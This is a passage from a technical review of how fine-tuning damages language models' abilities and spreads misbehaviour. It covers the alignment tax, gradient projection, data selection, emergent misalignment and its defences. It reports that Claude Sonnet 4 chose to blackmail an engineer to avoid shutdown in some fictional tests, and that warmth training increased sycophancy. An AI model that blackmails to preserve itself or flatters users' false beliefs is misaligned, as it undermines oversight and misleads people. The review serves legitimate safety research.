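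The developer also has to find out whether a missing ability is lost or merely not shown. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when they did this at the end of the new training. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

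This recovery test works best for facts. With a skill such as arithmetic, brief retraining may reteach part of the skill, so a developer should give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill, as a comparison. Prompting with a few worked examples is easier and can be tried first.

### Two early remedies

The best-known early remedies date from 2022 and 2023. In the first, OpenAI used pretraining text while training InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that this greatly reduced the losses in reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation without making people like the responses less. But the method requires access to suitable pretraining text.

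Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

As the reward of their 3-billion-parameter model rose, its translation and reading scores kept falling, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and ability than nearly every other method they tried. It beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, probably because the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the original data. However, Harmon and colleagues later found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

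### A tax that depends on the task

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the tax over eight seeds and used an equivalence test. The training data were 549 preference pairs about company filings. In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis, and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both responses called a software tool with the same arguments, but the rejected one named the wrong tool.

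Yuan trained a small adapter on Qwen3.5-4B using a length-averaged form of DPO, plus an SFT term to keep the chosen responses likely. Each test had 160 questions.

| Task | Before | After | Change, in points | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Write a tool request | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | 0 of 8 |

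Only extraction passed the equivalence test. On sorting, individual runs lost between 17 and 45 points, so a single run could have given a very misleading estimate.

The sorting task required the model to reply with one of five labels. Partway through training, about 20% of its answers were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, the share had fallen to 11%, but the model chose the wrong valid label 26% of the time. Invented labels therefore explain at most about a third of the final loss. A recovery test could show whether the model had retained the ability to sort the queries.

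A scoring program can create a false alignment tax, as it did for extraction. Midway through training, accuracy was 62% under strict matching, but 99% when Yuan also accepted "1" for "Item 1".

Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is less like the long chosen responses. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and extraction performance may have held up because the questions often concerned filings that also appeared in the training pairs. An alignment tax appeared even though the SFT term kept the chosen responses about as likely as before, so that safeguard alone does not prevent one. No run omitted the term for comparison.

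Drift was also a poor guide to the size of the accuracy loss. The average log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.04 nats per token for tool requests and 1.47 for sorting, but accuracy loss was almost nine times as large for sorting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) likewise found uneven effects over several rounds of DPO, with later rounds weakening some earlier preferences but leaving others unchanged or strengthening them.

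### Projecting the gradient

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, change the direction of each training step to interfere less with chosen abilities. Let $g$ be the gradient of the safety loss, and let $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be the loss gradients on small sets of examples, one set for each ability to protect. A small step $\Delta\theta$ changes the loss on ability $i$ by approximately $g_i\cdot\Delta\theta$. The method requires this approximate change to be zero for every $i$, so the step must be at right angles to all the $g_i$.

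To find the best such step, split $g$ into $g_\parallel$, which is a combination of the $g_i$, and $g_\perp$, which is at right angles to them. For any allowed step,

$$g\cdot\Delta\theta = g_\parallel\cdot\Delta\theta + g_\perp\cdot\Delta\theta = g_\perp\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Among steps of a given length, the safety loss falls fastest when the step points directly against $g_\perp$. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is therefore

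$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_\perp, \qquad g_\perp = g - \sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

The $u_j$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another that cover the same directions as the $g_i$. To build them, the method takes each $g_i$ in turn, subtracts any part along the $u_j$ already built, and rescales the rest to length 1.

Suppose a model has two weights, the ability gradient is (3, 4) and the safety gradient is (1, −2). The unit vector along the ability gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the safety gradient is −1. Subtracting −1 times this unit vector from the safety gradient gives a projected gradient of (1.6, −1.2).

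| Step, with a learning rate of 0.1 | Change in safety loss | Change in ability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Projected: (−0.16, 0.12) | −0.40 | 0 |

Here, protecting the ability reduces progress on safety by a fifth. But the projection also removes helpful overlap between the gradients. If the safety gradient were (1, 2), the ordinary step would reduce both losses, while the projected step would leave the ability loss unchanged and lower the safety loss by 0.016 instead of 0.50. A developer could avoid this by projecting only when the two gradients conflict.

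The protection also depends on the optimizer. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) points out that the first step of Adam, a common optimizer, keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry. If Adam were applied to the projected gradient, its first step would be something like (−0.1, 0.1), which would raise the ability loss by 0.1. Even with plain gradient descent, the calculation holds only for small steps.

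Sun and colleagues used 10,000 safety examples to train two models to refuse harmful requests. They protected two directions, helpfulness and truthfulness, each estimated from 200 examples. The table shows results after SFT followed by DPO. Resistance measures how well a model withstands two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training), and IFEval measures how well it follows instructions.

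| Training | Qwen2.5-7B resistance | Qwen2.5-7B IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B resistance | Llama-3.1-8B IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 73.4 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| 10,000 general examples added | 73.2 | 56.9 | 75.7 | 59.2 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 57.7 |

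Projection removed nearly all of Qwen's loss in instruction following and about 60% of Llama's, and it reduced resistance little or not at all. But Qwen's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was lower with projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%). The results have no error bars.

The paper's headline figure, an average of relative changes across ten benchmarks, is less informative. About 7.5 points of its 8.8-point rise for Qwen come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which accuracy went from 0.5% to 3.0%.

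The choice of reference examples matters, though perhaps not in the way the theory suggests. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 0.8%, while protecting only the gradient from 200 school arithmetic problems kept it at 3.4%. Those problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection may have preserved something broader, such as the model's tendency to attempt an answer. Counting how often each model declined to answer would test this explanation.

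Projection increased the time for SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while adding general examples increased it to 4 hours 5 minutes. Each protected direction also takes as much storage as a full gradient. The directions need regular updates, every 30 steps for SFT and every 5 for DPO in these experiments. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, DPO reduced SimpleQA accuracy as much as it did without projection.

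### Choosing less damaging preference pairs

A developer can also leave the algorithm alone and change the data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, who are not the group behind *Rebellious Student*, give each preference pair three risk scores:

- **Reference margin.** This is the chosen response's average log-probability per token under the original model, minus the rejected one's. A large gap in either direction counts as risky. For Llama, a positive gap counts three times as much as a negative one, so gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 score 0.3 and 0.1.
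- **Length difference.** The score rises with the gap between the two responses' lengths.
- **Similarity to general data.** This compares the words in the pair with those in a sample of ability tests, giving more weight to rare words.

The method, BALIGN, scales each score from 0 to 1, adds the scores with a chosen weight on similarity, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

To test the scores separately, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by each score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. Forgetting, the average drop on five ability tests, rose from 0.1 points in the group with the smallest reference margins to 3.5 in the group with the largest. For length difference, it rose from 0.4 to 2.2. Similarity hardly affected forgetting, but the model learned less about the preferences from pairs that were more like the general data.

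Kim and colleagues argue that a large negative margin is harmful because training has to overturn a strong existing preference. But DPO's loss depends only on change relative to the reference model, so every pair starts with the same weight, whatever its margin. Squeezing may better explain why they found large positive margins riskier, since the rejected response in those pairs is often already unlikely.

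The main experiment used 5% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. Each cell shows the points lost on ability tests, then the points gained in accuracy at ranking new preference pairs.

| Model and preference | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.4; 3.8 | 2.1; 3.2 | 0.9; 4.6 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.4; 8.7 | 1.1; 7.0 | 0.9; 10.8 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.3; 3.3 | 1.1; 1.9 | 0.4; 3.4 |
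| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.5; 8.1 | 0.7; 3.5 | 0.1; 8.4 |

A random selection already removed between half and four fifths of the forgetting, probably because the model trained for far fewer steps. The main advantage of careful selection was that the model also learned the preferences at least as well as it did from all the data. But ranking accuracy can improve while a model's writing gets worse, as in the SimPO run described earlier, so this experiment does not show that people would prefer the new responses.

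Selection takes at most one pass of the original model over the pairs, and training on the smaller set is much faster. The developer still needs a sample of general data and must tune the score weights. Discarding 95% of the pairs could remove the only examples of a rare but important behaviour, so it would be sensible to set those examples aside before filtering.

### How much comes from untargeted tokens

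Part of the tax can come from the intended change itself. A model that learns to refuse dangerous chemistry questions will score lower on a chemistry test that contains some. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports changes in capability, coherence and refusals separately, which makes this part of the tax easier to see. The developer should then check the refused questions for harmless ones, which the model was not meant to refuse.

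The remaining loss is unintended, but because of shared parameters, it need not come from updates on untargeted tokens. To isolate the contribution of untargeted tokens, a developer would need the following comparison:

1. Choose a task with a short, known judged span and no reasoning before it, such as naming the right tool.
2. Train one version on every token and another with a token mask that leaves only the judged span in the loss.
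3. Select checkpoints from the two versions that get the judged span right equally often on new prompts.
4. Give both the same ability tests, with refusals counted separately.

If $T_{\text{all}}$ and $T_{\text{span}}$ are the points each version loses, the share of the tax that depends on updates to untargeted tokens is

$$\frac{T_{\text{all}} - T_{\text{span}}}{T_{\text{all}}}$$

If the ordinary version lost 6 points and the masked one 4, the share would be one third. The share could also be negative, if training on the other tokens helps keep the model stable. In Yuan's two less affected tasks, results varied between seeds with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.3 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 10 to 20 runs of each version.

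No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, so the share of the tax that comes from untargeted tokens is unknown. Ye and colleagues varied how much of the reward reached the answer tokens, but they still updated the reasoning tokens and tested only mathematics. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* masked groups of tokens in a single update and measured how this changed another token's log-probability. Masking uncertain occurrences of the same word had more effect than masking random tokens. This confirms that updates spread between positions, but the experiment did not measure abilities. The learned masks of Christopoulou and colleagues reduced the drop in performance on general tests, but the masks did not follow the judged span, and the runs were not matched for reward.

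In Yuan's training pairs for tool requests, both requests had the same arguments after the tool name, so the company's stock ticker was an untargeted token. Over the eight runs, the model got 45 test requests wrong that it had previously got right. The ticker was wrong in 35 of these, and the tool in only 7. This fits DPO's tendency to make tokens shared by both responses less likely. But a ticker is also easier to get wrong than a tool name from a short list, and most of the training pairs did not involve tools. Repeating the runs with the arguments masked in both responses would show whether the updates on those tokens caused the errors.

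## Testing behaviour on unrelated inputs

A model can keep all its abilities and still behave differently on prompts unrelated to its training. Good results on the training task can't rule this out, because two models may behave alike on that task and very differently elsewhere.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, while trying several ways to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. With two of these defences, the models gave harmful answers to about 36% of new questions on the training subject, but on unrelated everyday questions the rate was 18.8% with one defence and 1.0% with the other.

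### The test procedure

1. Choose the test prompts before training. They should differ from the training data in subject and format, and some should resemble ordinary use.
2. Train a control model on harmless responses, keeping the prompts, the number of examples and the settings as similar as possible. When training uses whole-response rewards, the shuffled-score run described earlier can be one control, and a run that rewards something harmless can be another.
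3. Sample many answers to each prompt from the original, control and trained models.
4. Have a judge score each answer for the behaviour of concern and, separately, for coherence, without knowing which model wrote it. Check some of the scores against human judgments.
5. Compare the control with the original model, which shows the effect of fine-tuning in general. Then compare the trained model with the control, which shows the effect of what this training taught.
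6. Read some answers too, because a judge scores only the behaviours it was asked about.

Kaczér and colleagues used eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers did not count as misaligned. A model's misalignment rate can therefore fall because its answers become incoherent, so a developer should report the rates of both misaligned and incoherent answers.

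Detecting rare behaviours takes large samples. If none of $n$ independent answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so 1,000 clean answers rule out only rates above 0.3%. Answers to the same question are not fully independent, so adding questions is more useful than sampling more answers to each one.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code containing security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that the effect depends on the context in which the model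 learns to write insecure code, not on the code alone.

Kaczér and colleagues included the harmless control in their own experiments. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which was 0.08% for the original model.

| Subject of training | After harmless answers | After harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% |
| Law | 0.33% | 25.29% |
| Medicine | 0.00% | 19.75% |
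| Security | 0.12% | 26.25% |

For law, medicine and security, nearly all of the effect came from the harmful content. For code, the misalignment rate after training on harmless code was a third of the rate after training on insecure code, so comparing only with the original model would have exaggerated the effect of the vulnerabilities. Each figure comes from a single run.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect occurs in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It can occur even when training changes only a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind. The effect does not always require harmful examples. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced the effect by removing a model's refusals in one narrow domain. Kaczér and colleagues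 also cite cases in which the training data consisted of number sequences or unpopular aesthetic preferences. Reading the training data therefore cannot replace testing the model.

### Accuracy after training for warmth

Changing a model's tone can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing the facts. They used SFT to train five models on the rewrites, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

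All five models made more errors after training. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The increase was larger when the researchers added a personal statement to the question, or a wrong belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Questions | Additional errors in warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.4 |
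| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The first of these averages is below the 10-to-30-point range given in the paper's summary, and the other three are near its lower end. All four are still large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks.

Standard tests would have missed most of the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and school arithmetic and refused harmful requests about as often, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

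As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on concise, neutral versions of the same responses. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not reduce accuracy by itself.

The control also makes it less likely that the harm came from factual errors GPT-4o introduced while making the responses warmer. The researchers checked only 50 of its rewrites. But according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o made the neutral versions by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual errors introduced in the first rewrite would therefore have remained in the second, yet training on the neutral versions did little harm.

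The rewriting instructions asked GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to do this may also become more likely to validate the user's beliefs. The loss of accuracy would then be a side effect of the intended change rather than of updates to irrelevant words. The study does not test this explanation, and the warm and neutral responses may differ in other ways.

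### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. As Kaczér and colleagues summarize it, a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it would need to become misaligned in only one subject, and the general solution is also more stable. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution reached a lower loss even on the narrow task.

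Suppose two features of a prompt affect how likely a model is to give harmful advice. One has a strength of 1 on every prompt, and the other has a strength of 0.5 on medical prompts and 0 on all others. Training on bad medical advice has to raise the logit of the harmful answer by 2 on medical prompts.

Gradient descent from zero changes the two weights in proportion to the features' strengths, so they end at 1.6 and 0.8:

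$$1.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 2$$

The same weights raise the harmful answer's logit by 1.6 on every other prompt, so 80% of the change carries over to those prompts. A change limited to medical prompts would leave the first weight at 0 and raise the second to 4. That solution is more than twice as far from the starting point (4 compared with 1.8), and nothing in the medical data favours it.

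Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty can suppress the broad change, but that a little more training without the penalty brings it back. The example suggests that this happens because each unpenalized step on medical data again changes the first weight twice as much as the second, even if the model has already reached the narrow solution.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that fine-tuning causes the effect by interfering with a shared internal mechanism, which erodes the model's existing safety training. The experiments on removing refusals fit this account well. But if all fine-tuning eroded safety, the harmless controls should also have become misaligned, and only the control trained on code noticeably did. The two explanations are compatible, since weakening a general tendency to behave well may be the easiest way to fit harmful examples.

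### Five defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. The table gives averages over the four harmful datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how well the model learned the behaviour in the training data. That behaviour is harmful here, but it stands in for any narrow behaviour a developer wants to teach.

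| Defence | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Harmful on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-space distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaved data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
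| Selected interleaved data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

A KL penalty on the training data prevented most of the spread and kept answers coherent, but the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behaviour. A weaker penalty was enough for code. For medicine, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.03 restored the learning but left 10.3% of unrelated answers misaligned.

The penalty kept the model from learning a harmless task with altered arithmetic. In the simplest version, plus and times swap meanings, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three altered versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training, although the model could still learn the version with normal symbols.

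A penalty of this strength should not have blocked learning entirely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy-weighted divergence, the best probability $p$ for a token that the examples always use satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\beta p}$$

where $q$ is the original probability. Even a token that starts at 1 in 10,000 should end at about 89%. The failure may therefore depend on how the software scales the penalty across tokens, or on the short training run. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

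LDIFS, a feature-space method, penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states of the original and trained models at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on misalignment. Changing the penalty's strength a hundredfold also made little difference, so even the strongest setting may have been too weak to test the idea properly.

For persona-vector steering, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's hidden states under a system prompt that made it malicious and under one that made it helpful. They added this vector to the hidden states during training and removed it afterward. Because the vector already pushes the model toward harmful answers, training needs to change the weights less in that direction. This was the most effective defence on average, but the model learned less of the narrow behaviour in three of the four subjects.

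Steering also interfered with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With steering at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%. Steering may do more harm in GRPO than in SFT because the steered model has to write the responses it learns from, whereas the training text in SFT is fixed. With the KL penalty, final accuracy was 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 61% at $\beta = 1$.

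**Inoculation prompting** takes a similar approach using the system prompt. During training, the prompt describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant, and the developer removes it before use. The method did not impede GRPO, but it prevented less than half of the misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, but harmful answers on the training subject also fell, from 44.4% to 31.7%.

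The simplest defence is to interleave the training data with harmless conversations on many subjects. In the example with two features, training on these conversations would penalize any increase in the first weight, making the narrow solution better. Adding 5% more data prevented most of the misalignment without reducing what the model learned, though many answers remained incoherent.

Kaczér and colleagues then selected conversations that a misaligned model would find especially unlikely. For each one, they computed the average negative log-probability per token under the original model, $L_{\text{orig}}$, and under models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects, $L_{\text{mis}}$. The score is

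$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very easy answers from dominating. They added the highest-scoring conversations after removing refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent. Scoring 10,000 conversations would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs.

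They conclude that selected data is the best defence overall. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model support this, but in the larger model, adding 5% selected data left 4.5% of answers to unrelated inputs misaligned, hardly better than 5.2% with random data. The advantage was clearer when they added 50%: 0.3% of answers were misaligned with selected data and 1.0% with random data.

A third kind of interleaved data deserves more attention. The researchers took random prompts and had the original model write the answers. In the larger model, adding 5% of this data left 5.1% of answers misaligned, about the same as the other two kinds, but only 1.8% were incoherent, compared with more than 7% for both. SFT on the original model's own answers is closely related to a KL penalty, because its expected loss on a prompt $x$ is

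$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does not depend on the trained model, so training on these answers acts as a reference-weighted KL penalty on unrelated prompts and leaves the model free to change on the training task. Kaczér and colleagues did not test combining the selected prompts with answers from the original model.

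### When good behaviour does not spread

Bad behaviour can spread from a few thousand narrow examples, but good behaviour does not always spread this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from making harmful choices in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 made such choices in 22% of tests. The table shows the rate after SFT on different data.

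| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, with a harmless choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on this test. In separate automated audits, however, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while training on the advice data gave the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail but still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can therefore hide misalignment without removing much of it.

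The advice data worked only when its answers were good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape alignment. Some fixes carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced these problems on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and in larger models.

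These findings are compatible with the account of emergent misalignment. In the earlier example, most of the change spread because the general feature was stronger than the medical one. If the general feature had a strength of 0.5 and the specific one a strength of 1, the weights would end at 0.8 and 1.6, and only 20% of the change would spread. Artificial dilemmas with a recognizable format may be closer to this case, although Kutasov and colleagues did not measure such features.

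People also hold the two kinds of training to different standards, so the same degree of spread could look alarming in one case and disappointing in the other. They call misalignment broad when a few percent of unrelated answers become harmful, but they consider a safety measure inadequate if it leaves a few percent of harmful answers in place.

### From imitation to rewards

Most of this evidence comes from SFT, although behaviour can also spread after training with rewards, as in the goblin case. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to SFT.

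We can't infer from the SFT results how large the spread would be with whole-response rewards, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already writes. Before training, 2.96% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the coding questions were harmful, compared with 0.23% for medicine. At those rates, about 38% of GRPO groups of 16 answers would contain at least one harmful answer for code, but only about 4% would for medicine. The effects of a faulty reward that favoured harmful answers could therefore spread quickly from one subject and hardly at all from another. The GRPO experiment by Kaczér and colleagues does not measure this spread, because it tested whether the defences interfered with learning arithmetic, not whether they prevented misalignment.

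These experiments also do not show whether updates on untargeted tokens caused the change. In the insecure-code data, SFT trained the model on both the vulnerable lines and the ordinary lines around them, and none of the comparisons separated their effects. A developer could repeat the masked comparison described for the alignment tax, using unrelated prompts instead of ability tests. If the model trained only on the judged span misbehaves as often as the model trained on the whole response at the same reward, the intended change is enough to explain the misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, and finer credit assignment is unlikely to prevent it.
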